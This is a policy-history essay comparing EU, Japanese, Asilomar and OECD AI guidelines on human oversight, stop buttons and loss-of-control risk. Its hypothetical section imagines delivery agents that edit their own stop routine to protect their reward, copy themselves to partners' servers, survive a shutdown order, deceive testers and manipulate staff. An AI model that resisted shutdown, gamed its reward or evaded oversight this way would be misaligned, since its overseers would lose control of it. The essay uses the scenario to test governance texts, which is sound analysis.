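The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) derived ethical principles from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties, then turned those principles into requirements for AI systems. The first of the seven requirements in the final version is human agency and oversight. Agency means people understand a system well enough to make their own decisions about it and to challenge it. Oversight means people monitor the system and can intervene.

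The guidelines base the human oversight requirement mainly on respect for human autonomy, so its purpose is chiefly to protect people's freedom to decide. This affects what counts as good oversight. A job applicant rejected by a program needs someone to review her case, and a week's delay may do little harm. If the same company's delivery robots go out of control, the company needs someone who can stop them within seconds.

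AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) called the requirement "Governance of AI Autonomy", with "human oversight" in brackets. A footnote described five levels of machine autonomy, and the draft called for more testing and stricter governance as autonomy increased. The final version based the rule on oversight instead, so a system needs more testing and governance when people can exercise less oversight over it.

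The final rule addresses loss of control better than the draft's. A simple trading program may have little autonomy in the draft's sense, but if it makes thousands of trades a second, nobody can check them in time, so the final rule would require strict testing. The rule depends on an honest estimate of how much oversight people exercise, because someone who watches a screen without understanding it exercises hardly any.

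### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The experts described three ways to organise oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. For example, a nurse might confirm each dose before an automatic pump delivers it. The experts conceded that this is often neither possible nor desirable. Kitano had made the same argument in Tokyo about self-driving cars.

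With a human on the loop, people can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it once it is running. For example, an engineer sets the limits within which software may redirect electricity, then monitors it from a control room. The definition mentions intervention only at the design stage. Read literally, it doesn't require that she be able to stop the software from causing a blackout, although the experts surely meant it to.

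A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides when and how to use it. For example, a city council is in command of software that looks for welfare fraud if it can refuse to use the software, restrict it to certain cases or let officials overrule it. The Cabinet Office's rule that people decide how to use AI is similar, but the EU guidelines also mention the ability to override a system's decision.

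The European Commission lists all three as ways of providing proper oversight, and an organisation can combine them. If a city runs driverless buses, for example, a control room can watch the fleet while the council decides which streets the buses use. The council's authority over routes will not help passengers if the control room cannot stop a bus.

### Questions about stopping a system

The group turned each requirement into questions for the people who build or deploy AI. On oversight, it asked who the "human in control" is and when and how that person can intervene. For self-learning or autonomous systems, it also asked whether the organisation has more specific controls and how it would detect and respond to a failure. It asked whether these systems have a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation where needed, and whether this aborts the whole process, aborts part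 of it, or hands control to a person.

The last question is useful because an abrupt stop can be dangerous, as the Japanese ministry's experts noted in 2016. But the EU guidelines include no question about whether anyone has tested the button or whether the system might learn to avoid it. They also set no standard that the answers must meet. A company could answer that its system has no stop button and still sell it, without showing its answers to anyone.

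The group was uneasy about publishing the list. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the European Commission, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the members had planned to try the list on a few real uses of AI first but ran out of time. They therefore released it for a pilot phase. The Commission now offers developers a revised version, known as ALTAI, which still includes the question about a stop button.

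### Weapons and long-term risk in the two versions

The draft had a section on five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that poses as human, scoring citizens, autonomous weapons, and longer-term concerns. The experts kept all five topics in the final version but moved them from the first chapter to the end of the document, after the assessment list and examples of AI's benefits.

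On autonomous weapons, the experts supported a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 that called for a common, legally binding position on human control and related questions. They warned of an uncontrollable arms race and of wars in which people give up almost all control. The draft also included the counterargument that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, for instance by sparing children, but the final version omits it. Japan's council had dropped its own military principle for the sake of international agreement. The European experts had an easier task because their parliament had already taken a position they could endorse.

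The long-term section changed much more. In the draft, AI HLEG introduced it with a notice that its members had found the subject "highly controversial" and had not reached agreement. The group wrote that some developments might be very unlikely but extremely harmful. Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision.

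Footnotes in the European draft explained the dangers. Conscious machines might suffer on a large scale or need rights. Artificial moral agents, which would reach their own moral judgments and act on them, could make it harder to keep responsibility with people. Self-improving AGI might stop sharing human values even if its designers had carefully built them in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each round of improvement. The Asilomar principle on self-improving AI had demanded strict control but did not explain, as this footnote did, how control could fail.

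| Subject | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Main text, as self-improving AGI, with an explanation of how it could go wrong | Name only, in a footnote |
| Artificial consciousness and moral agents | Main text, with explanations | Names only, in the same footnote |
| Superintelligence | Not mentioned | Name only, in the same footnote |
| Likelihood | Perhaps "very low" | Uncertain |
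| Response | Invest resources in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Assess the concerns regularly |

The final main text still has a paragraph on long-term concerns, which the experts described as having a potentially high impact. Possible examples appear only in the footnote, where a single sentence states that some people would include AGI, superintelligence and the others, while many consider them unrealistic.

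Some of the changes were reasonable. "Uncertain" is probably a fairer description than "very low", since nobody had a sound way to calculate the probability, and regular assessment suits a risk that may grow as the technology improves. But the experts did not specify who should carry out these assessments, just as they had not said in the draft who should invest the resources. They had also removed the explanation of self-improvement, which left little guidance for an official who wanted to start an assessment.

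### Divided respondents and a divided group

In the draft, the experts had asked the public for views on long-term risk. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the page for the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Smuha calls AGI and artificial moral agents the most blatant example of conflicting responses. Respondents disagreed about whether these topics belonged in the guidelines and, if so, how to describe them.

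She does not report how many took each side, and the numbers would have been weak evidence of wider opinion, because people with strong opinions are the most likely to write in. But the experts did learn from the responses that they would disappoint many people whatever they chose.

The same disagreement divided the group until the final hour of its last meeting. According to Smuha, most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they argued about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. This probably explains why the experts put what they agreed on in the paragraph and the disputed examples in the footnote.

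### The abandoned red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, took the dispute to the press. In interviews with Klöver and Fanta for *No red lines*, he said the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out completely. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial recognition and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

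A company can respond to a "concern" by writing down how it weighed the benefits against the risks, whereas a red line would require it to abandon the project. Metzinger said that industry representatives had pressed the group to remove the term "red lines", along with the word "non-negotiable", from the entire document. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, attributed the removal of "red lines" to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed the industry association Digitaleurope. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a "breakthrough" because such a diverse group had produced it.

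Other evidence supports the basic account. The law firm Freshfields reported that a leaked early draft listed "Red Lines" for things that "should not happen on EU-territory", whereas the December 2018 draft had "critical concerns" instead, so the group had dropped the list before the public consultation began. Industry was also well represented, with 23 members from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society by Metzinger's (2019) count. Klöver and Fanta put the industry total at 26 by including lobbying associations.

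Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Metzinger as calling the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. Metzinger complained that the group that wrote the guidelines had destroyed their substance on long-term risks and concrete applications. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, had helped him draft passages that the group did not use, and shared his disappointment.

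Smuha defended the process. The group had to decide by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. This is a good answer to the charge that industry dictated the text, but a weaker one to Metzinger's complaint about what was missing, because a consensus rule also helps a faction keep things out.

Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher and also a member of the expert group, answered Metzinger and other critics in May 2019 in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. He argued that the guidelines supplemented existing law, gave Europe a common benchmark, and could inform later legislation. He thought regulation might sometimes be premature or stifle valuable innovation. He did not discuss the red lines or long-term risk.

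Floridi may have played a direct part in the cuts to the section on long-term concerns. According to Klöver and Fanta, he and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in the document. No other account confirms this, and the article contains no response from either of them. Klöver and Fanta also overstated the cuts when they wrote that the section had disappeared completely apart from a footnote, since a paragraph remained.

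If the report of the threat is right, academics did at least as much as industry to move AGI into the footnote. That would fit Smuha's observation that the division over AGI often did not follow the members' professional interests. Pressure from companies therefore plausibly explains the loss of the red lines, but it does not explain well the retreat on long-term risk, where the experts disagreed about whether the danger was real.

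### Human oversight in the AI Act

In June 2019 the group went beyond voluntary guidance and recommended that the EU explore binding rules for the critical concerns. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation represented in the group, also urged the Commission to set red lines.

The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 proposed legal requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight. The Commission describes the paper as largely inspired by the group's work. Two ethicists from the group disagreed, and complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

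The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes several of Metzinger's red lines, at least in part. It bans some kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires AI systems that talk to people to disclose that they are machines, unless this is obvious. It does not cover AI used only for military purposes, so it has no equivalent to the red line on autonomous weapons.

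Article 14 of the Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they are relying too much on the output, and disregard or reverse it. These people must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

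This corrects two weaknesses of the earlier texts. A stop button is now a requirement instead of a question on a form, and the requirement applies to both the company that builds it and the hospital or bank whose staff have to press it. But whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. Software that ranks job applicants needs human oversight under Article 14, while a far more capable programming assistant may not.

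Companies have also had to wait for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish them, as Access Now noted, but was still collecting comments on a draft in mid-2026, according to the software industry association BSA. Under the Act, most duties on high-risk systems were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them, to as late as December 2027.

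### Loss of control in the code of practice

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Developers of the most capable models must now assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm across the EU. The preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as problems of control and of alignment with human intent.

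Independent experts then worked out the details in a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. They listed four systemic risks that developers must always consider: loss of control, large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They named deception, self-replication, self-improvement and a model's resistance to having its goals changed as possible causes.

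The concern about self-improving systems, which the ethics group had cut from its main text in 2019, therefore returned six years later in more detail and with practical consequences. Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety promise to work out scenarios for each risk, test their models, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and may go ahead with a model only if it stays within that limit. The Japanese draft of 2017 had no such condition. However, each company sets its own limit, and loss of control is the hardest of the four risks to measure because a deceptive model could pass the tests.

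The code was still voluntary in 2026, but the duty it covers is legally binding. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

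The Act's rules are weakest before release because they mainly cover models that companies put on the European market. A model that a company uses only for its own internal work may fall outside them. The Japanese guidelines made a similar exception for closed laboratories. Such an exception is reasonable for a robot confined to a laboratory, but a model that can copy itself or deceive its testers could escape its developers' control before they offer it for sale.

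## One self-modifying system judged by each document

Suppose a delivery company uses a network of AI agents to run 400 robots and vans in a city. The agents plan routes, share out parcels and deal directly with the computers of twelve partner firms, such as warehouses. The company bought the driving software from a vendor and wrote the planning agents itself. It lets these agents improve their own scheduling code and rewards them for on-time deliveries.

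A stopped robot makes no deliveries, so every order to stop lowers the agents' score. Three weeks after the launch, the agents rewrite the code that handles these orders. They also copy parts of themselves to the partners' servers, which have spare computing power. A week later, a robot knocks over a cyclist and the company orders a shutdown, but no part of the system stops.

### Before the launch

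Under the Japanese draft of 2017, developers should try to verify and validate controllability in advance. The ministry's summary that July did not mention closed test environments, but 総務省's 2019 table comparing AI guidelines, *AIガイドライン比較表*, lists sandbox experiments under the draft's controllability principle. The drafters therefore kept this idea from December 2016 in some form.

Two companies would have this duty. The secretariat's issue paper of December 2016 proposed that anyone who combines several AI systems into one should count as a developer, and that developer status should depend on the relationship between the parties. The vendor is then the developer in relation to the delivery company, and the delivery company is the developer in relation to its customers. This is sensible for a product that several firms build in steps, but it is less clear who developed the new stop routine,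 since nobody at either firm wrote or tested it.

The timing is a bigger problem, because tests before launch would have examined a version that still obeyed orders to stop. The Asilomar Principles handle this better. They call for AI systems to be safe and secure "throughout their operational lifetime", so the company would have to keep checking the agents after each rewrite. Their self-improvement principle would also require strict control, although the company could argue that it had designed the agents only to adjust their schedules.

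The EU guidelines offer the most practical preparation. An engineer who carefully answered their questions about self-learning systems and stop buttons would probably notice that the agents could edit the stop routine. A careless engineer could simply answer that the system had a stop button, which was true at launch but could become false if the agents changed the routine.

The Social Principles are more useful to the city than to the company. A council that heeded the Cabinet Office's warning against relying on one type of AI might keep a second delivery service under contract, so that pharmacies still received medicines if the first service failed for any reason.

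### When the agents spread

The ministry's study group (AIネットワーク化検討会議) found in 2016 that failures can spread from one system to others, and it wrote a scenario about unforeseen links between systems. Its only scenario about deliveries is much milder. A household robot passes its owner's conversations to drones, the drones deliver unwanted goods, and nobody can correct the service properly. The group suggested a complaints desk and limits on the drones' access to homes.

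In the city, the copies are on the computers of firms that did nothing wrong. The 2017 draft is little help here because it asks developers to pay attention to their own systems. In December 2016, the secretariat suggested looking into ways for AI systems to diagnose and adjust each other, which might have helped. A warehouse's system could then report that the delivery agents had started storing code on its server. But a faulty agent could also use such a connection to change other systems.

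The EU ethics guidelines set higher expectations than the Japanese ones for firms whose systems interact with the agent. Their requirement on technical robustness, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) quotes in its table, covers other agents, "human and artificial", that may interact with a system in a hostile way. A warehouse firm that followed it would have restricted what a visiting agent could write to its server. Under the Japanese guidelines for users, the firm would mainly have to bear in mind that networks can amplify risks.

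### When the shutdown fails

The study group advised disconnecting a hijacked robot first. Disconnecting a whole fleet can be dangerous, because 400 vehicles would lose contact with their planners in the middle of traffic. AIネットワーク化検討会議 had recognized part of this problem. Its tasks under the controllability principle included studying how to isolate AI by dividing networks virtually and how to control AI after a network break, but it did not propose a solution to either.

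Removing the batteries would stop the robots but not the copies on the twelve partners' servers. If each partner independently has a 90% chance of clearing its servers by morning, the probability that all twelve succeed is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28%. A single remaining copy might be enough to start the trouble again, so someone would need the power to make all the partners act together. Soft law cannot create that power, but it can recommend that governments give it to someone, and none of these texts contains such a recommendation.

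The company may even have followed the 2017 draft, since it paid attention to controllability, tested the agents, and can explain to its customers what went wrong. Hori, the technical adviser, had suggested in 2016 that control could be spread among citizens, perhaps with a guardian AI for each person. Under this arrangement, a resident could stop a robot at her own gate, but she could not reach the copies.

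The ministry's 2019 guidelines for users come closest to an emergency plan among the Japanese texts. In them, the ministry asks users to prepare for harm in advance and, afterwards, to cooperate with the other parties in finding the cause and preventing a repeat. The guidelines give little help during the failure itself. Hatakeyama and Oiso, in *AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質*, found that the ministry's principles also differ from international discussions on how to respond to emergencies, including threats to national security, even where the headings look the same.

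The other texts are mostly useful after the failure. In the Social Principles, the Cabinet Office made those who develop, supply and use AI responsible for the consequences, "depending on the nature of the problem". It also wanted government, industry and the public to work together to identify problems and decide on rules. These provisions might help the cyclist's lawyer and regulators the following year. Under one of the Asilomar principles, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, so the company would need records that the agents could not rewrite. The EU question about whether a stop procedure hands control to a person matters most during the failure, but only if the company had dealt with it before the launch.

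### Agents as capable as people

Now suppose the agents are as capable as a good programmer and a good manager. They can read the company's emergency plan, rent servers under a false name, and send a partner's staff a convincing email asking them to leave the machines on. They can also behave well when they detect a test.

The system would stay at the same stage in the 2016 scenarios no matter how capable it became. But the advice to disconnect it would no longer be enough, because the agents could prepare for being disconnected.

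The 2017 draft covers AGI but sets no extra duties for it, and it gives no further guidance once tests no longer show how the system will behave.

The Social Principles do not adequately cover the e-mail. The Cabinet Office warned against people who misuse AI to manipulate the decisions of others, but here no person is doing the manipulating. The rule that people decide how to use AI also gives little protection if the agents mislead them about what they are deciding.

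The EU rule that less oversight calls for more testing is still sound, but it sets no minimum level of oversight for launching the system. The Asilomar principles on value alignment and self-improvement apply in full, but they contain no method for meeting them.

### Agents beyond people

Finally, suppose the agents go on rewriting themselves until the company's best engineers can no longer follow their code or their plans.

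Of the measures in the 2017 draft, only supervision by trustworthy AI might still work. One member, Shimpo, a professor at Keio University, had proposed a "humanity first" principle that bears on this case. It meant, among other things, that AI must not surpass the value or existence of human beings. The secretariat proposed instead that AI must not damage the value of humanity, with reference to human rights law. The 2017 draft contains a similar clause, but it concerns how AI treats people and does not limit how capable AI may become.

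For this city, the 2016 scenarios offer only a proposal to limit the development of AI that might rebel, which would come too late. The Cabinet Office promised to revise the Social Principles as technology progressed, and the final EU guidelines call for regular assessment of long-term concerns. The footnote on self-improving AGI that AI HLEG cut from its 2018 draft comes closer to describing what happened to the stop routine.

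Of these texts, only the Asilomar Principles have a rule specifically for superintelligence, the common good principle. A company that built a superintelligent system to deliver parcels more cheaply would violate it, even if the system obeyed every order. The Asilomar Principles do not cover what anyone should do once such a system exists and does not obey.

| Text | Risk named | Risk assessed | Duty assigned | AGI or superintelligence |
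|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry scenarios, 2016 | Yes, including self-modification and spreading failures | Partly; no scenario for self-modification | Responses listed, mostly without saying who should act | Superintelligence named in the April slides, without a scenario |
| Ministry draft, 2017 | Yes, including self-replication | No | Developers test in advance and pay attention to supervision | AGI covered by the same duties as other AI |
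| Social Principles, 2019 | Only indirectly, as rare events, attacks and dependence | No | "Society" manages risk; people decide how to use AI | Not mentioned |
| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | Yes, including self-improvement and self-replication | No | Strict control, but by nobody in particular | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all |
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Yes, as failures of self-learning or autonomous systems | Left to each organisation | Organisations answer questions about oversight and stopping | Named in a footnote; regular assessment |

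### What the Japanese drafters borrowed

Copying could explain these overlaps, but it cannot explain the ministry's original list. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, Wright reports that one member of the ministry's conference told him its principles combined existing ones, including those of the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute. But the ministry circulated its eight principles, including controllability, in April 2016. The IEEE published the first version of its own text on 13 December 2016, the date of the secretariat's issue paper, and the Asilomar conference took place the following month.

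総務省's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017) shows that the ministry collected comments until 31 January 2017. The Asilomar participants therefore met during the Japanese consultation, when the Japanese summary already included advance testing, supervision and shutdown. The Japanese drafters could have used the finished Asilomar text only in the six months before they released their own draft. In that time, their main changes to controllability were softer verbs and a wider exemption for closed research, neither of which resembles anything in the Asilomar Principles.

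Self-replication is the idea the Japanese drafters most likely borrowed from Asilomar. It is missing from the 2016 scenarios and from the December paper's section on controllability. The Asilomar participants then included it in their principle on self-improvement, and the following summer the Japanese conference named it as one of the risks behind its own principle. But this is thin evidence of borrowing, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also discusses AI that copies itself, and the Japanese drafters had been citing that book since April 2016.

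Wright's interviewee may have been thinking of the institute's earlier work. In December 2016 the secretariat cited the institute's 2015 research agenda to support verification and validation under the principles of controllability, security and safety. The Asilomar participants later wrote that AI should be safe, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The texts probably resemble each other here because both groups knew the 2015 agenda. The interviewee may also have meant the principles for AI users, which the ministry began publishing in 2018, when the Asilomar text was easy to consult.

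In the 2019 comparison table, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) matched the Asilomar Principles with Japanese ones. It reasonably put human control in the same row as controllability. It matched value alignment with human dignity, and matched diversity and inclusion with the principle that superintelligence must serve all humanity. It put recursive self-improvement under safety, where the Japanese entries cover robots injuring people and the inspection and repair of machines. Nothing in that row indicates that the Asilomar principle concerns a different kind of danger.

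The table omits four of the 23 Asilomar principles. Two of them, on the goal and the funding of research, don't fit easily into a list of values, and the same may be true of the third, on capability caution. The fourth, on catastrophic and existential risks, would have fitted well next to the OECD's text on risk management, which the ministry did include, so the layout does not explain its absence. The ministry may have left it out by mistake, but no Japanese principle would have matched it anyway.

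The Japanese conference came close to capability caution in 2017, when it cited uncertainty about the technology as a reason for not excluding AGI from its draft. It also remarked that groups abroad were including AGI, which may well refer to Asilomar. But it made these points in a reply to a commenter and did not turn them into a principle.

Bostrom's influence is easier to trace, because in December 2016 the secretariat cited his book in support of both the closed laboratory and the supervision of systems in use. It applied some of his methods for containing a superintelligence to AI in general.

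## Institutional and economic reasons why catastrophic risk stayed marginal in Japan

Economic and political pressures are a more promising explanation than ignorance for why catastrophic risk stayed marginal in Japan, because the ministry's drafters had cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* since 2016. Japan wanted AI to make up for its shrinking workforce, officials did not want to burden developers, and several ministries were competing over AI policy. This explains quite well why Japan gave developers so few duties. It explains less well why officials wrote less about loss of control in 2019 than in 2016, since most of these pressures existed in both years.

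### How the OECD and the G20 treated the subject

Other governments also gave catastrophic risk little attention in 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI on 22 May, less than two months after Japan adopted the Social Principles. That standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), does not mention AGI, superintelligence or existential risk, and it has no clause about stopping a system.

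In the closest passages, the OECD called for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" and for systems that do not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The safety rule applies throughout a system's life, even under misuse or "other adverse conditions", so an official could stretch it to cover AI that escapes its operators' control. But the OECD's own examples of risks were privacy, digital security, safety and bias. In the foreword to *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, an OECD book from the same year, the organisation's secretary-general limited the subject to AI "in the present and near term".

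G20 ministers met in Tsukuba that June under Japanese chairmanship and issued the G20 AI Principles (2019), which copy the OECD's almost word for word. In their joint statement, the G20 ministers (2019) listed the challenges of AI as changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethics, new digital divides and the need for skills.

Japan helped to shape the OECD and G20 texts, so they are not fully independent evidence. All three committee members interviewed for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* said that the Japanese documents had influenced the international agenda, particularly the OECD's principles. The international texts may therefore leave some subjects out because the Japanese documents did. But Japan had also been promoting controllability abroad since 2016, and the OECD did not make it a principle, so other governments were apparently even less interested in the subject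 than Japan was.

Broader surveys show a similar pattern. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries, all published between January 2016 and July 2019. It scored each document's coverage of 25 topics as 0 (missing), 1 (passing mention) or 2 (substantial discussion). Public bodies concentrated on unemployment and economic growth. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), governments, companies and non-governmental organisations all neglected existential risk. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also reports that government and industry documents systematically overlook future systems and the risks of more capable AI.

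In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) compared 22 guidelines, reported that none discussed AGI, and thought the omission justified because the technology was "purely speculative". This report cannot be right as it stands, because his sample includes the Asilomar Principles, which have a rule on superintelligence, and OpenAI's 2018 charter, which is mostly about AGI. He suggested that guidelines omit AGI because computer scientists write most of them and take the idea less seriously than philosophers do. But in the Japanese ministry's subcommittee, computer scientists such as Hori and Kurihara were among those who proposed ways to control dangerous AI.

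Japan's silence about existential risk therefore needs no explanation specific to the country. Japan was unusual in that its officials raised loss of control in 2016 and then gave it less attention, and a good explanation has to account for that timing.

### AI as the answer to an ageing population

Japanese officials and companies often presented AI as a remedy for the country's demographic problems. Wright reports that the 2017 draft guidelines linked AI to solving the problems of a low birth rate and an ageing population. That same year, a health ministry panel called AI vital for an ageing society and mentioned AI's ethical and social problems only briefly.

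The electronics industry association JEITA agreed. Its *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Realize SDGs and Society 5.0* (2018) lists a shrinking population, the rising cost of nursing care, struggling regional economies and limited energy as problems that AI could help solve. JEITA called the arrival of AI a "golden opportunity to make people and society happy". "Society 5.0" is the government's name for a future society that uses digital technology to combine economic growth with solutions to social problems.

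Japan was also worried about its competitors. In its national AI strategy of June 2019, the government wrote that the contest between the United States and China had left Japan behind. Officials trying to catch up had an obvious reason to talk more about opportunities than dangers.

Japan's need for AI to make up for a shortage of workers could justify tolerating more ordinary accidents, but not indifference to a catastrophe. If a care home can fill only seven of its ten night shifts, a lifting robot that occasionally bruises a patient may be better than leaving patients without help. That reasoning does not justify accepting a risk to everyone in the country, including people who get no benefit from the robot.

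JEITA represented an industry that stood to profit from wider use of AI, but it also raised concerns about control. It wrote that AI was about to surpass people in some fields and might make judgments with consequences its users neither expected nor intended. It wanted a legal safety net and systems to record and monitor "unnatural behavior". These proposals concerned products rather than superintelligence.

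Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because Japan's population was already ageing when the ministry's study group wrote about stray robots in 2016. Demography helps explain why all the Japanese documents are so hopeful about AI, but not why loss of control received less attention later.

### Developers' burdens and soft law

The wish to avoid burdening developers clearly affected the 2017 draft, in which the drafters softened their demands after objections from business. The economy ministry followed the same policy in 2021, when it concluded that Japan did not need binding rules for AI in general, at least for the moment. In CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka summarised the aim as getting the most benefit from AI "rather than suppressing it out of overestimated risks", but did not identify which risks he thought people overestimated.

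*Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) lists the government's three official reasons for preferring soft law: AI could relieve labour shortages, lawmakers cannot keep up with the technology, and detailed rules could stifle innovation. The government stated all three in the preface to its 2024 guidelines for business.

These reasons explain why the Japanese drafters wrote "strive" and "desirable" instead of "must", but not why they left a topic out, because soft law can mention any risk. The Asilomar Principles name existential risk even though they are not binding. The Cabinet Office could have written that the government should study how AI might cause a catastrophe without imposing any costs on Toyota or Hitachi.

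The argument about speed can also be used for legislation as well as against it. If a law takes three years to pass and the technology changes every six months, rules about a particular technique will be out of date by the time they pass, but a rule that operators must be able to stop their systems would stay relevant longer. Slow lawmakers also have more reason to start early, before a danger is obvious.

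This explanation is most convincing as an account of how officials learn about risks. Under the economy ministry's approach, which it calls "agile governance", the government sets goals, companies choose how to meet them, and everyone revises the rules as experience accumulates. Habuka wanted countries to share reports of AI incidents because, in Habuka's view, rules should respond to concrete needs instead of abstract concepts.

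Agile governance works well for self-driving cars, because if one car misjudges a junction, its maker can correct the software in all of them. It works badly for a disaster too large to put right afterwards, because an official who waits for incidents before writing a rule will have nothing to go on until it is too late. However, the ministry published its main reports on agile governance from 2019 onwards, after loss of control had already lost prominence, so the approach may have kept the subject marginal but cannot have been the original cause.

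Yoshinaga argues that soft law works in Japan because companies fear for their reputations, want to keep government support and know that stricter rules could follow. Leading firms also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, so they feel committed to the result. This is plausible for a Japanese manufacturer with decades of contact with its ministry, but less convincing for a foreign company with the most capable models. Japanese businesses may need that company's models more than it needs the Japanese government. Yoshinaga says that foreign companies could also face closer supervision or limits on their operations, but she gives no example.

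### Ethics as an aid to adoption

ELSI, the study of a technology's ethical, legal and social implications, began in 1990 as part of the Human Genome Project in the United States. The Japanese government first mentioned it in a policy document in 2004 and has relied on it ever since. Japan's main association of AI researchers set up an ethics committee in 2014, after criticism of a sexist cover on its journal, and the committee took the same approach.

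Wright draws on Mikami and colleagues, who study science policy and argue that Japanese officials treat ethical questions as problems to solve so that society can benefit from a technology. Engineers do their work first, and ethicists then deal with its effects. In its science plan for 2016 to 2021, the government wanted ethical guidelines "as and when necessary in response to advances in leading-edge research". A government council wrote in 2020 that the social sciences should help to "smoothly promote practical use" of research results.

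For many products, this order does little harm. If patients dislike a care robot's voice, the hospital can change it after a trial. But if AI might become impossible to control, people have to decide whether to build it before they discuss how to introduce it. ELSI, as Mikami and colleagues describe it, gives ethicists little chance to raise that question.

ELSI was already well established when the ministry's study group proposed limits on developing AI that might rebel and the secretariat proposed testing dangerous systems in closed laboratories, so it did not entirely prevent discussion of catastrophic risk. But it probably made such proposals easier to neglect, because nobody in the process had the job of pursuing them.

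Wright argues that Japanese officials placed the risks of AI in the future and so neglected present harms such as sex discrimination. This is almost the opposite of the complaint in this section, but both can be right, because officials described the distant benefits of technology in much more detail than the distant dangers.

In 2019 the government launched its Moonshot research programme with ¥100 billion. The programme's first goal is to free people from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time" by 2050, and others include controlling the weather and making people hibernate on journeys between planets. The government was willing to fund ideas that sounded like science fiction, so that alone cannot explain why it avoided AGI. Sudoh had said that the Social Principles were for the next few years, which may explain why they omit AGI, but other officials were planning for 2050. The ELSI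 approach helps to explain why officials funded work on distant benefits but left distant dangers until the technology arrived.

### Wording for both the United States and China

The Cabinet Office's council wanted wording that both the United States and China could accept, so it dropped its principle against military AI. The strategy achieved that aim, as more than 50 governments, including the American and Chinese ones, have agreed to the G20 principles.

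Drafters who need everyone's agreement have good reason to avoid optional topics. Suppose a drafter adds an optional sentence about human extinction, and each of 20 governments independently has a 5% chance of objecting to it. The probability that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The timing fits this explanation better than it fits the earlier ones. Japan presented its principles to the G7 in 2016, but by late 2018 Sudoh was preparing for the G20, which, unlike the G7, includes China. However, the ministry had already weakened the controllability principle by July 2017, so the new audience can explain only part of the change.

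There is also no sign that anyone on the council proposed a principle on existential risk and withdrew it to please another country. It is also unclear whether the US and Chinese governments would have objected. The Obama administration discussed AGI in a 2016 report, though it expected the technology to be at least decades away. The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, which the Chinese science ministry supported, encouraged research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence. They came out after Japan's Social Principles, so the council could not have consulted them, but they suggest that the subject was acceptable in China. Both governments had more reason to object to limits on military AI, because they were developing it.

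### Three ministries and the word "network"

Rivalry between ministries may partly explain the communications ministry's phrase "AI network society". One of Wright's interviewees described a "political struggle between three ministries" over which should be responsible for AI. The economy ministry could claim it as an industry, and the education and science ministry as a technology. The interviewee said the communications ministry brought AI into its own field by emphasising networks.

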